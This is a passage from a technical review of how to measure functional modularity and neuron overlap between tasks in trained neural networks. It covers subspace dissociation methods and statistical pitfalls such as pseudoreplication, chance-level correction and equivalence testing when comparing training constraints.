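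Suppose the two-neuron network only has to report whether u and v are positive or negative, and both signals come from the same distribution, symmetric around zero. Ablating either neuron alone lowers accuracy to 75% on both tasks. All four drops are 0.25, so the DDI for neurons is 0. Ablating z₁ lowers accuracy on the first task to chance and leaves the second intact, and ablating z₂ does the opposite, so the DDI after rotation is 0.5. That is the highest possible value here unless ablation lowers accuracy below chance. A DDI of 0.5 can therefore mean perfect separation on one pair of tasks and partial separation on another.

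### Softplus and tanh networks

Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 of the tasks that Yang and colleagues had used. Some networks had the softplus activation function, whose output is always positive, and others had tanh, whose output can be negative. Both kinds reached at least 95% accuracy on every task. The main comparison used Anti (responding opposite a stimulus) and DM1 (picking the stronger of two stimuli), the unrelated pair for which 74% of softplus neurons but only 30% of tanh neurons were specialized. The DDI for each level was as follows:

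| Method of separation | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, ranked by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better assignment of neurons raised the tanh score only to 0.08. A researcher who ablated sets of neurons would conclude that the tanh network had no separate parts for the two tasks, yet a rotation reveals a clear double dissociation. In the softplus network, the rotation scored slightly higher than the linear map. Every rotation is a linear map, so this difference must come from the search or from chance variation between trials.

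The tanh functions are still less separate than the softplus ones. A response counts as correct if it falls within 36 degrees of the target, so a network responding in random directions would be right 20% of the time, which would lower its accuracy by about 75 percentage points. The softplus scores are close to 75 points, while the best tanh score is well below that.

In a second experiment, rotation failed too. Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks on a task in which moving, colored stimuli appear and a signal indicates whether to report the motion or the color. The DDI was near zero for neurons and for rotations, whatever the size of the blocks. With linear maps, it was about 0.28. The average accuracies show where this figure comes from:

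| Ablated part | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on color |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Color block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual block | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Subtracting the larger collateral drop (3.6 points) from the smaller intended drop (31.4 points) gives a DDI of 0.278. Guessing would be right half the time, so the DDI can't exceed about 0.37 unless accuracy falls below chance. The networks reached three-quarters of that maximum. But ablating the residual block lowered accuracy by about 15 points on both tasks. The DDI doesn't measure this shared part, so a high score doesn't mean that a network divides completely into two.

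The same networks also show that finding a direction that carries information doesn't establish that the network relies on it. Saha and colleagues used regression to find the direction that best predicted motion strength and the one that best predicted color. These directions were nearly perpendicular, and each accounted for over three-quarters of the variance in its variable. Yet ablating either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

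### Shared dynamical motifs

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo had already suggested that the organization of tanh networks might be hidden in this way. They studied networks trained on 15 tasks and looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the inputs do. For example, a ring of fixed points lets a network store a direction, because each point can represent a different angle. They call a structure like this, together with the activity around it, a dynamical motif.

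Different tasks often used the same motif. In one network, Driscoll and colleagues gradually changed the task signal from "respond in the remembered direction" to "respond in the opposite direction" and tracked the fixed points at each step. The memory ring persisted throughout, which suggests that both tasks used it. For two less similar tasks, the relevant fixed point jumped partway through. The researchers note that a different path between the signals might have avoided the jump, so this method is better at showing that tasks share a motif than at showing that they don't. Networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, also shared motifs, so a shortage of neurons probably doesn't explain the sharing.

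Motifs lined up with clusters of neurons only in networks whose activations could not be negative. Driscoll and colleagues explain this by saying that motifs that might interfere with one another need perpendicular subspaces. Two patterns of activity are perpendicular if multiplying them neuron by neuron and adding the products gives zero. If no activation is negative, no product can be negative, so every product must be zero and no neuron can be active in both patterns. With tanh, which allows negative activations, the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular even though each uses both neurons. A network with no negative activations could still vary along these directions by adding a constant to every activation, but these networks also had a penalty on strong activity, which discouraged this.

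In the tanh networks, Driscoll and colleagues found similar relationships between the stages of different tasks, such as remembering and responding, but no matching clusters of neurons. Their evidence came only from the networks' activity. Saha and colleagues also ablated the mixed directions, but only for a few pairs of whole tasks, not for individual motifs.

Tanh and softplus networks probably differ by more than a rotation of their axes. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* compared networks trained on the same tasks with different activation functions. In examples with ReLU and sigmoid, which like softplus are never negative, weak inputs moved the activity very little and strong inputs moved it a long way. In tanh networks, the two distances were more similar. The activation function may therefore affect how a network solves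 a task as well as which neurons it uses.

### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces for content and style in vision models, and for syntax and meaning in language models. Here they trained Q on examples that matched in one respect and differed in the other, such as two scenes painted in the same style. The training made matching examples similar within the relevant block. They then tested whether an example's nearest neighbors in each block shared the property that block was meant to capture.

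In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, an image's neighbors in the style block shared its style 16 times as often as its neighbors in the content block did. The ratio was 7 after a rotation and 1.1 when Q could only reorder neurons. For content, the ratios were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.02. Most other vision models showed the same pattern, but the ResNet family, an older design, did not separate style well at any level.

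In the language model Pythia 410M, sets of neurons again separated syntax from meaning poorly. After a linear map, searching with the meaning block found a sentence with the right grammatical structure only 6% as often as searching with the syntax block. A rotation worked nearly as well as the linear map for syntax and about equally well for meaning.

The paper's abstract describes these results as dissociations under ablation, but the experiments measured retrieval and did not test whether ablating a block removed an ability. Retrieving information from a block does not show that the model needs that block. The motion and color directions, for example, carried information that the network could do without. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this gap and propose testing whether removing the content block impairs object recognition but not texture judgments.

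### Could the map create the separation?

A flexible enough map might produce a separation that the network doesn't have. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted nonlinear maps can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, their maps perfectly matched untrained language models with random weights to an algorithm for identifying a sentence's indirect object, so a perfect match of this kind isn't evidence of what a network has learned.

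Sutter and colleagues note that the problem doesn't arise with linear maps, the only kind Saha and colleagues use. But general linear maps still allow considerable freedom. With a rotation, ablating a coordinate removes activity along the same direction that determines the coordinate's value, whereas with a general linear map the two directions can differ. This extra freedom can't explain the score of 0.37 for Anti and DM1 in the tanh network, because that score came from a rotation. It matters most for the motion and color networks, where the separation appeared only with the general linear map.

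The limit on the condition number gives only partial protection. Saha and colleagues enforced it through a penalty, and some maps in their vision experiments reached values around 10,000. In the two-direction example, a map with that value could separate directions about 0.01 degrees apart. Saha and colleagues report that separation also appeared at much lower values, so it didn't depend on the extreme maps.

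Testing on new trials guards against maps that fit accidental features of the training trials. The linear scores of 0.70 and 0.47 are the best across all block sizes and condition-number limits tested, so they are somewhat inflated. But an accuracy measured on 500 trials has a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points, so choosing the best of several settings could not raise a true score near zero to 0.47.

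Saha and colleagues also ran several controls:

| Control | Result | Result for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DM1 and the same task with a delay | DDI at most 0.05 | 0.70 (softplus) and 0.47 (tanh) for Anti and DM1 |
| DM1 and the same task with a second channel to ignore | DDI at most 0.05 | The same |
| Random maps with the same stretching factors, motion and color | DDI 0.001 | 0.26 for learned maps |
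| Maps learned from shuffled answers, motion and color | DDI 0.01 | 0.26 for learned maps |
| Shuffled content and style labels, Swin-Base | Ratios near 1 | 16 for style, 5.3 for content |

The random maps are an easy test to pass, because a random subspace is unlikely to be important for just one of two tasks. Shuffling the answers is a stronger test of overfitting, but it destroys the relationship the method relies on, so there is little left to find. The overlapping tasks are more informative because the activity and answers are genuine and the method has the same freedom, yet it still doesn't separate tasks that share their main computation. Saha and colleagues obtained a similar result when they tried to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's identity. Content determines identity, so a block with all the content must also contain the identity, and the method could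 not separate them.

These controls make it unlikely that any two tasks would appear separate after a linear map. They don't rule out a more specific error, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes for activation patching. Suppose neuron p copies u but has no effect on the output, while neuron d could affect the report of u but is always zero. Ablating either neuron alone doesn't change the output. But if a researcher ablates the combined direction (p + d)/√2 and converts back to neuron activations, p becomes u/2 and d becomes −u/2. Because d is no longer zero, it disrupts the report of u. The ablation looks selective, although the network never used this direction to compute u. The same error can occur in subspaces with many dimensions.

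Testing on new trials would not expose the error, because the ablation causes the same damage on them. Shuffling the answers would not expose it either, because nothing would then lead the method to select p. The risk would be higher if training rewarded damage directly, but Saha and colleagues train each block to carry the answers to its task and consider damage only when choosing which version to keep. A more direct check would be to test whether the directions that affect the output also vary during normal trials.

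### What high neuron overlap implies

High neuron overlap is therefore weak evidence that computations are entangled. Two tasks may share neurons because they use the same computation, like the two tasks with a common memory ring. They may also use different computations in separate subspaces, as Anti and DM1 largely do in the tanh network. The overlap suggests entanglement only if neither explanation applies, and the Jaccard index cannot distinguish these three cases.

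Brain recordings show the same ambiguity. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) describes recordings in which different kinds of information occupied distinct subspaces. The responses of individual neurons varied continuously rather than forming separate groups, so any division of the neurons into modules would have been arbitrary.

Failing to find separate subspaces is also inconclusive, because the search might have missed them or the computations might separate only under a nonlinear map. But allowing nonlinear maps would bring back the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified. A successful separation supports the narrower claim that someone can disrupt one task through a known subspace and largely spare the other, even without understanding what the subspace computes.

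A set of tasks may not be separable all at once, even if every pair is. Suppose two neurons serve three tasks, one at a time, and each task uses a different direction, 120 degrees from the other two. For any pair, a linear map with a condition number of only about 1.7 gives each task its own coordinate. But two neurons provide only two coordinates, so no map can give each of the three tasks its own, and ablating one task's coordinate in a map made for two tasks will also damage the third. Saha and colleagues separate two functions at a time and leave larger sets as an open question. Separating all 45 pairs of tasks in a ten-task network would not show that the network has ten separate parts.

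## Comparing overlap distributions between differently trained networks

To learn whether a training constraint changes overlap, researchers train several networks with the constraint and several without, measure the overlaps in each network, and compare the two sets of values. The comparison can be misleading even if every value is correct, because the values depend on one another and the constraint may also change how many neurons are active, how large the modules are, or how well the networks perform.

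### Distributions over neurons, pairs and runs

An overlap distribution can contain one value per neuron, one per pair of modules, or one per run (a network trained from its own random starting weights). Per-neuron values include the fractional task variance and the number of modules the neuron belongs to. Per-pair values are usually Jaccard indices, and a network with ten tasks and one module per task has 45 of them. To get one value per run, the researcher has to summarize each network, for example by averaging its 45 indices.

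The average overlap doesn't show how overlap varies across pairs of tasks. Suppose two networks each perform four tasks, which make six pairs. In the first network, every pair has a Jaccard index of 0.2. In the second, tasks 1, 2 and 3 overlap with one another at 0.4, and task 4 shares no neurons with any of them, so three pairs are at 0.4 and three are at 0. Both networks average 0.2, but only the second has a module that a researcher could ablate without removing neurons that another task uses.

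Pooling the pairs from several runs also hides differences between the runs. Suppose one penalty produces ten networks that all have these uneven overlaps, with three pairs at 0.4 and three at 0. Another penalty produces five networks with all six pairs at 0.4 and five with all six at 0. The pooled histograms are identical, with 30 values at 0.4 and 30 at 0, but the first penalty separates one task from the rest in every run, while the second separates all the tasks or none of them, depending on the run.

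Two networks can have the same overlap between every pair of modules and still share neurons differently. Suppose each network has modules of 100 neurons for ten tasks, and every pair of modules shares exactly 20 neurons, a Jaccard index of 0.11. In one network, the same 20 neurons could belong to all ten modules, with the other 80 in each module belonging to that module alone. In the other, 300 neurons could belong to three modules each, in varying combinations, leaving only ten neurons per module that belong to no other. Counting how many modules each neuron belongs to distinguishes the two cases.

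### What the tests compare

A test of means, such as Welch's t-test, checks whether two averages differ by more than random variation would produce. It can't detect how the two four-task networks differ, because their averages are equal.

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions. Let F₁(v) and F₂(v) be the fractions of values in the two samples that are no greater than v. The test uses the largest gap between these cumulative curves:

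D = max over v of |F₁(v) − F₂(v)|

For the four-task networks, D is 0.5. For example, half of the uneven overlaps lie below v = 0.1, and none of the even ones do. The test is sensitive to differences in spread and shape as well as in the average, but a significant result doesn't show which of these differs, so the researcher still has to look at the curves.

A permutation test gives a p-value for any chosen summary, such as the difference in means, the difference in how many pairs share nothing, or D. The test shuffles the labels "constrained" and "unconstrained", recalculates the summary, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

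The standard p-values for the t-test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assume that the values are independent. A permutation test requires only that the shuffled items would be interchangeable if the constraint had no effect. Independently trained whole runs meet this requirement, but individual pairs do not, because several come from the same network.

### Why the run is the unit

Suppose a researcher trains five networks per condition on ten tasks and pools the overlaps, which gives 225 values per condition. For two large samples of n values each, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is significant at the 5% level if D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). With n = 225, this threshold is about 0.13.

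But the 45 values from one run share the same starting weights and training history. If a network ends up with few active neurons, all its overlaps will tend to be high. If differences between runs account for 30% of the variance in overlap, the variance of each condition's average is 1 + (45 − 1) × 0.3 = 14.2 times what it would be for independent values. The 225 values then estimate that average only about as precisely as 16 independent values would. Ignoring this in a t-test would produce a significant difference in roughly 60% of experiments in which the constraint had no effect, instead of 5%.

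Biologists call this error pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) illustrates it with two rats, each measured ten times, from a population whose true average is 50. If a researcher treats the 20 measurements as independent and tests whether the population average is 50, the p-value is 0.00000027, and the researcher would confidently reject a true hypothesis. Averaging each rat's measurements first gives a p-value of 0.29. Taking more measurements of the same two rats would not help, because only more rats provide new information about the population.

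Lazic defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that an experimenter can randomly assign to a treatment. A researcher can assign a run to training with or without a penalty, but can't apply the penalty to one pair of tasks and withhold it from another pair in the same network. The sample size in the example is therefore five per condition. In *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) surveyed animal experiments that treated the parents and measured the offspring, and found that only 22% had replicated the correct unit.

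The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one summary value and compare the five values from one condition with the five from the other. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is then significant only if every run in one condition has a higher value than every run in the other, in which case D = 1 and p = 2/252, or about 0.008. If D = 0.8, p = 20/252, or about 0.08. A permutation test on the difference in means is less strict. If the two runs nearest the boundary between otherwise separate groups swap places, it gives p = 4/252, or about 0.016.

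Reducing each network to a single summary value discards the shape of its distribution over pairs. To keep that information, the researcher can calculate D from all 225 values per condition and get the p-value by shuffling whole runs, so that the 45 values from each network stay together. The lowest possible p-value is still 0.008, but the test can now detect the difference between even and uneven overlaps.

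Adding runs is more useful than adding tasks. With 20 tasks, each network would provide 190 pairs instead of 45, but the sample size would still be five. With 30 runs per condition, as Shi and colleagues used, a gap of only about 0.37 is significant in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on one summary per run.

Researchers can also train networks in pairs, giving both the same starting weights and applying the constraint to only one. Analyzing the difference within each pair removes variation due to the starting weights, but five pairs are too few for a two-sided permutation test to reach p < 0.05. If the constraint had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Five differences have 32 possible combinations of signs, so the lowest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. With six pairs, it is 0.03.

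Instead of averaging, one can fit a multilevel model, which keeps all the values and estimates the variation between runs and within runs separately. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* discusses such models for neuroscience data in which several measurements come from the same cell or animal. Overlaps are more complicated because each value belongs to two tasks as well as to a run.

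### Pairs that share a task

Each of the ten tasks appears in nine pairs, so every pair shares a task with 16 of the other 44. If the module for task 1 contains many irrelevant neurons, all nine of its overlaps will probably be too low.

Using one summary per run takes care of this dependence if the researcher wants to draw conclusions only about these ten tasks. It becomes a problem when the question concerns the pattern across tasks, such as whether the same tasks overlap in both conditions. The Mantel test is designed for such questions. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* describes the procedure for distances between items, and it works in the same way for overlaps:

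1. Multiply each entry in one matrix by the corresponding entry in the other, and add the products.
2. Randomly relabel the tasks in one matrix, moving each task's row and column together, and calculate the sum again.
3. Repeat this many times and find how often a relabeled matrix gives a sum at least as high as the original.

*Statistical Inference in Political Networks Research* (2017) explains that moving rows and columns together preserves the structure of the matrix while breaking its relationship to the other matrix. If task 1 overlaps unusually little with every other task, it still does after it is relabeled "task 7". Shuffling the 45 entries separately would scatter its nine low values and destroy the dependence the test must account for.

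The same principle applies when researchers compare overlap within and between groups of tasks. They should shuffle the group labels of tasks, as Han and colleagues did for their four domains, rather than the labels of pairs. Ten tasks can be split into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.008, however clear the pattern is.

Han and colleagues also compared the overlap matrices of their six models by rank correlation, which is 1 if two models put the pairs of tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.70 for the overlap matrices and 0.59 for the cross-ablation matrices. The p-values for the cross-ablation matrices came from a standard formula that treats pairs of tasks as independent. A test that randomly relabels the tasks would have been safer, although correlations this strong over so many tasks would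 probably still have been significant.

A Mantel test can't show whether the amount of overlap has changed. If a penalty raised every overlap by 0.2, the two patterns would still match perfectly. A non-significant result is also hard to interpret because, as *A Kernel Independence Test for Geographical Language Variation* (2016) points out, the test examines the correlation between distances, not whether the underlying variables are independent.

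Both conditions should include the same task pairs. Suppose the nine pairs involving task 10 each have an overlap of 0.5 and the other 36 each have an overlap of 0.2, for an average of 0.26. If the constrained networks fail to learn task 10 and the researcher excludes it only for them, their average will be 0.20 even if the constraint has not changed any of the remaining pairs. Matching the pairs also makes consistent changes easier to see. If three pairs go from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the two sets of values cover much of the same range, but every pair has fallen by 0.1. But the 45 differences for ten tasks share tasks and runs, so a paired t-test that treats them as independent would repeat the original mistake.

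If the researcher wants to generalize to other tasks of the same kind, the tasks are a sample too. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, should then draw tasks rather than pairs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) compares circuits from thousands of different analyses of the same task in GPT-2. It likewise resamples the analyses rather than the pairs, because pairs that share an analysis are dependent.

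A bootstrap sample of ten tasks can contain the same task more than once. On average, 4.5 of its 45 pairs will match a task with itself and have a Jaccard index of 1. If the true average is 0.2, leaving these pairs in raises the expected estimate to 0.28. Mahale found that such pairs made his confidence intervals unusable for groups of two to five analyses.

### Silenced neurons

Suppose a penalty leaves only 200 of a network's 1,000 neurons active, and the researcher assigns 50 neurons to each module in both conditions. The modules in the penalized network now come from a much smaller pool, so they share more neurons by chance. The last three rows add a hypothetical measurement:

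| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Active neurons | 1,000 | 200 |
| Neurons that two random modules share | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Jaccard index expected by chance | 0.026 | 0.143 |
| Neurons that two real modules share | 10 | 18 |
| Measured Jaccard index | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Overlap rescaled so that chance is 0 and the maximum is 1 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The chance level rises more than fivefold even if the penalty has not changed how the remaining neurons are organized. In the hypothetical measurement, the Jaccard index doubles, but the rescaled overlap hardly changes. Tasks in the penalized network do share more neurons, which matters to someone who wants to ablate one task and spare another. The rescaled overlap indicates whether tasks share more neurons than expected by chance in the smaller pool.

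Constraints used in practice can silence this many neurons. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) placed 400 recurrent neurons on a 20-by-20 grid and trained the network on the 20 tasks of Yang and colleagues, with a penalty that increased with connection length. Only about 100 neurons remained important, mostly in the middle of the grid. For modules of 25 neurons, the overlap expected by chance would be 0.03 if they were drawn from all 400 neurons, but 0.14 if they were drawn from only those 100.

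Liu and colleagues took this into account when they tested whether neurons with similar functions were close together on the grid. As a baseline, they shuffled the positions of the important neurons 10,000 times and left out the silent ones. Shuffling all 400 neurons would have scattered the important ones over the empty parts of the grid, so the trained network could have looked clustered by comparison only because its active neurons were in one place.

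They counted a neuron as important if the sum of its task variances exceeded 0.001. This criterion would also exclude a neuron like g_A, which is constant but necessary, so ablation is a better way to check whether a neuron is unused.

### Differences in size, cut-off and accuracy

A percentage cut-off can apply to all neurons or only to active neurons. In the example, the top 5% of all neurons is 50 in both conditions, which makes the chance levels in the table unequal. The top 5% of active neurons is 50 without the penalty and 10 with it. The chance level is then 0.026 in both conditions, but the smaller modules may leave out neurons that the tasks need.

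The same cut-off rule can therefore produce modules of very different sizes. Shi and colleagues used a 75th-percentile threshold, which selected about a quarter of the weights without a penalty but far fewer under a strong one, presumably because most weights no longer had a measurable effect to rank. They reported these fractions alongside their measure of specialization, and the two changed together.

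Differences in size can even reverse a comparison. Mahale translated each circuit into a standard statement about which layers mattered and how widely the computation was distributed, then measured how often two circuits produced different statements. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When all sizes were pooled, the statements differed in 73% of pairs of real circuits and 68% of pairs of random circuits of matched sizes, so the real ones seemed less consistent than chance. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed in 27% of real pairs and 42% of random pairs. This happened because a large random circuit has connections to every attention head and MLP block, so all large random circuits produced the same statement. Mahale studied only one model and one task, but the problem can arise whenever researchers pool modules of different sizes.

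Low overlap can also look more dramatic when the circuits differ in size. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) traced circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with several versions of attribution patching. On one task, two versions gave circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.086, which the researchers describe as almost disjoint. But one circuit had 10 connections and the other had 28, so the index could not have exceeded 0.36. The circuits shared three connections, or 30% of the smaller one.

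Differences in accuracy can also change overlap. If a constrained network reaches 70% accuracy on a task and an unconstrained one reaches 98%, the constrained network may not have learned the computation the researcher wants to locate. Its importance scores may also be less reliable, which makes its modules noisier. Researchers can compare the networks when they reach the same accuracy, but one may then have trained for much longer than the other. They can also discard runs below a minimum accuracy. However, if the constraint causes half of the runs to fail, the remaining runs may differ from typical ones, so researchers should report how many they discarded in each condition.

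Network size should also be the same in both conditions. Csordás and colleagues found that the proportion of weights shared between addition and multiplication changed as they enlarged the network, even though their smaller networks could already solve the problem.

No single cut-off solves all these problems, so researchers should compare the conditions at several cut-offs chosen in advance. If the constrained networks have less overlap at the top 1% of neurons but more at the top 10%, reporting only one of these results would be misleading.

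### Untrained networks

Overlap in an untrained network comes from the inputs and the architecture, so it provides a baseline. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) compared a trained vision transformer and the language model Mistral 7B with randomly initialized versions of the same models. They scored MLP neurons by comparing their average activation on one class of images or type of text with their activation on a broader set of data. They then removed the selected neurons to confirm that accuracy fell on the relevant data.

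They then measured the overlap between pairs of selected sets by dividing the number of shared neurons by the size of one of the two sets. The pattern of high and low overlaps was similar in the trained and random networks, but the magnitudes differed. In both models, training moderated the most extreme overlaps. Some related classes, such as two groups of vehicles, shared few neurons in the random vision network but considerably more after training. In Mistral, overlaps became lower overall.

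Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that some of the structure may be present before training. In the vision transformer, differences in module size could account for part of the similarity between networks. Each module contained 12.5 ± 6.0% of the neurons, and with their measure, the overlap expected by chance equals the fraction of neurons in the other module. A large module therefore appears to overlap more with every other module, and this would happen in both networks if their module sizes matched. For Mistral, the comparison used the top 1% of neurons for every type of text, so size can't explain the similarity. A more likely reason is that even random weights turn similar inputs into similar activations, so biology abstracts and medical papers activate many of the same neurons before training.

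This evidence is limited because Pochinkov and colleagues used one random network for each model, and they say that their interpretation needs more rigorous statistics. It still shows that a sensible-looking pattern, with related tasks overlapping more than unrelated ones, can arise without training.

If a penalty acts only during training, both conditions start from the same kind of untrained network, so initial structure alone can't explain a difference between them. The untrained baseline matters more when the conditions also differ in architecture or activation function. It is also needed to judge how much of the overlap in either condition developed through training. Researchers have to define modules in the untrained network by activations or effects on the output, because its accuracy is already about chance and wouldn't drop meaningfully if units were removed.

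### Shuffled modules and reliability

To get a baseline for each run, the researcher shuffles the assignments by drawing random sets matched by layer, as before, but only from active neurons. The researcher then subtracts the average overlap of these sets from the measured overlap, which gives one corrected value per run to compare between conditions.

Shuffling doesn't show whether the modules are reliable, and unreliable modules can make tasks look separate when they are not. Suppose two tasks depend on the same 100 of 1,000 neurons in both conditions. Without the constraint, the assignment procedure finds 90 of these neurons for each task and adds 10 irrelevant ones at random. With the constraint, it finds only 60 and adds 40. If the errors for the two tasks are independent, the expected Jaccard index is about 0.68 without the constraint and 0.23 with it. The index falls because the constraint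 made the neurons harder to identify, even though the tasks still share all of them.

A researcher can detect this error by measuring reliability, for example by comparing modules from two halves of a task's data, as Feldhus and colleagues did for their circuits. If modules from half the data had the same error rates as the full modules in the example, two modules for the same task would also overlap by 0.68 without the constraint and 0.23 with it, so overlap between tasks would be as high as reliability allows in both conditions. In practice, modules from half the data are usually noisier, so the researcher should also use half the data to measure overlap between tasks.

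Méloux and colleagues estimated reliability by tracing circuits from 100 resampled versions of each dataset. Across three models and three tasks, two circuits for the same task in the same model had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. With newly generated examples or rephrased prompts, the average was about 0.79. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

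A study can compare two training conditions even if the reliability of its modules is below 0.8. If modules are equally unreliable in both conditions, the errors will usually make a real difference look smaller. Unequal reliability is a bigger problem because it can create a difference that isn't real, so researchers should report reliability separately for each condition.

### When a test finds no difference

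A non-significant result does not show that two conditions have the same overlap. The constraint may have no important effect, or the researcher may have trained too few networks to detect one. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence testing to distinguish these possibilities.

For an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin, the range of differences they consider too small to matter. They then usually run two one-sided tests. With a margin of ±0.05, the first tests whether the true difference is below 0.05, and the second tests whether it is above −0.05. If both are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

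Suppose the average overlap is 0.20 without a constraint and 0.22 with it, and runs within each condition have a standard deviation of 0.05. The conclusion depends on the number of runs:

| Runs per condition | 90% confidence interval for the difference | Significant difference at 5%? | Equivalent within ±0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.04 to 0.08 | No (p = 0.54) | No |
| 30 | −0.002 to 0.042 | No (p = 0.13) | Yes |
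| 100 | 0.008 to 0.032 | Yes (p = 0.005) | Yes |

With five runs, the experiment is inconclusive. With 30, it provides evidence that any difference is small. With 100, it shows a difference, but one too small to matter by the researcher's own standard. A researcher who looked only at significance would treat the first two cases alike. Pooling 45 pairs from each of the five runs would make the interval far too narrow and could produce a false finding of equivalence.

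Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before they see the results, because almost any two conditions are equivalent within a wide enough margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing it on the smallest effect that would be of interest. Tomek and colleagues suggest considering what difference would still support the theory in question, or whether the field has a standard range. Drug regulators have a standard range for comparing two versions of a medicine, but overlap research does not. A researcher could instead use ablation to find how large a change in overlap must be before damage to one task noticeably affects another, and set the margin below that.

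Networks with equivalent average overlap can also differ in how that overlap is distributed. The two four-task networks have exactly the same average, so no number of runs would reveal a difference in it. Claiming that a constraint leaves the organization unchanged requires separate equivalence margins for other summaries, such as the spread of overlaps across pairs or the number of neurons that belong to several modules.

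### What a well-run comparison licenses

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 60 training runs to two groups of 30, one with a penalty and one without, using the same architecture, tasks and training data. The groups have equivalent accuracy and module reliability, within margins set in advance. After correction for the overlap expected by chance among active neurons, average overlap is 0.08 lower with the penalty (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.11), and the difference has the same sign at every planned cut-off. The researcher can then conclude that the penalty reduced average overlap by about 0.08 for this architecture and these tasks, with modules defined by this assignment rule. To extend the conclusion to other tasks or architectures, the researcher would need to sample those too. A claim about how easily people can understand the networks would require a separate measurement.

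## How training constraints change specialization and overlap

Researchers have trained networks with sparsity penalties, wiring penalties, dropout, pruning and restricted connections, and several report that a constraint made their networks more modular. None of the experiments described here compared the Jaccard index between tasks in networks trained with and without the constraint. They measured how strongly each weight's importance is concentrated on one task, how well the connections divide into groups, or where related neurons lie. Each of these can change without changing the number of neurons two tasks share.

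### Sparsity penalties

An L1 penalty on the absolute values of the weights and an L2 penalty on their squares differ most in how they treat small weights. The slope of |w| has the same size everywhere except at zero, so L1 pulls a weight of 0.01 toward zero as hard as a weight of 1. The slope of w² is 2w, so L2 pulls the smaller weight only one-hundredth as hard as the larger one. L1 can therefore remove a weight that contributes little, while L2 usually leaves it with a small value. In a network trained on several tasks, L1 could cut the weak connections through which a neuron affects tasks it hardly helps.

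Shi and colleagues tested this on their five rules of binary arithmetic. They trained 30 networks at each of several L1 strengths, including 0, 1, 5 and 10. Their charts use these values, but the coefficient in training was one-fifth as large. At strength 5, they also tried L2 and a penalty on the square root of |w|, which pushes small weights toward zero more strongly than L1 does.

After training, the researchers set each of a network's 194,700 weights to zero, one at a time. A weight's score for a rule is the average squared change this causes in the rule's outputs. The rule's mask, which serves as its functional module, contains the weights that score in the top quarter of their weight matrix and above 10⁻⁹.

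Each mask therefore contains about a quarter of the weights, unless the penalty leaves fewer than that with a measurable effect. Five masks of that size must overlap because their sizes add up to 125% of the weights, but five much smaller masks need not overlap at all. Counting shared weights would not separate the penalty's effect on specialization from its effect on mask size.

Shi and colleagues instead calculated a modularity score, M, for each matrix. They divide each weight's score for a rule by the average squared size of that rule's outputs, and replace it with zero if the weight is not in the rule's mask. Call the result V_r for rule r. For each weight,

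a = Σ_r V_r
z = (Σ_r (V_r/a)² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

and for the whole matrix,

M = Σ a·z / Σ a,

where the last two sums run over all weights with a nonzero total. The total importance of a weight is a, and z measures how far this importance is concentrated on one of the five rules. A weight that matters to only one rule has z = 1, and a weight that matters equally to all five has z = 0. If 80% of a weight's importance is for one rule and 20% for another, the squared shares add up to 0.68, and z is (0.68 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.6.

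M can be high even when rules share nearly all their weights. Suppose one weight has an importance of 9, all for rule 1, and 100 other weights each have an importance of 0.01, spread evenly over the five rules. M is then 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, which suggests strong specialization. But the mask for rule 1 has 101 weights, the mask for rule 2 has 100, and they share 100, so their Jaccard index is 0.99. Because the importance scores are squared changes, a weight with ten times the effect of another counts 100 times as much, so a few influential weights can determine M.

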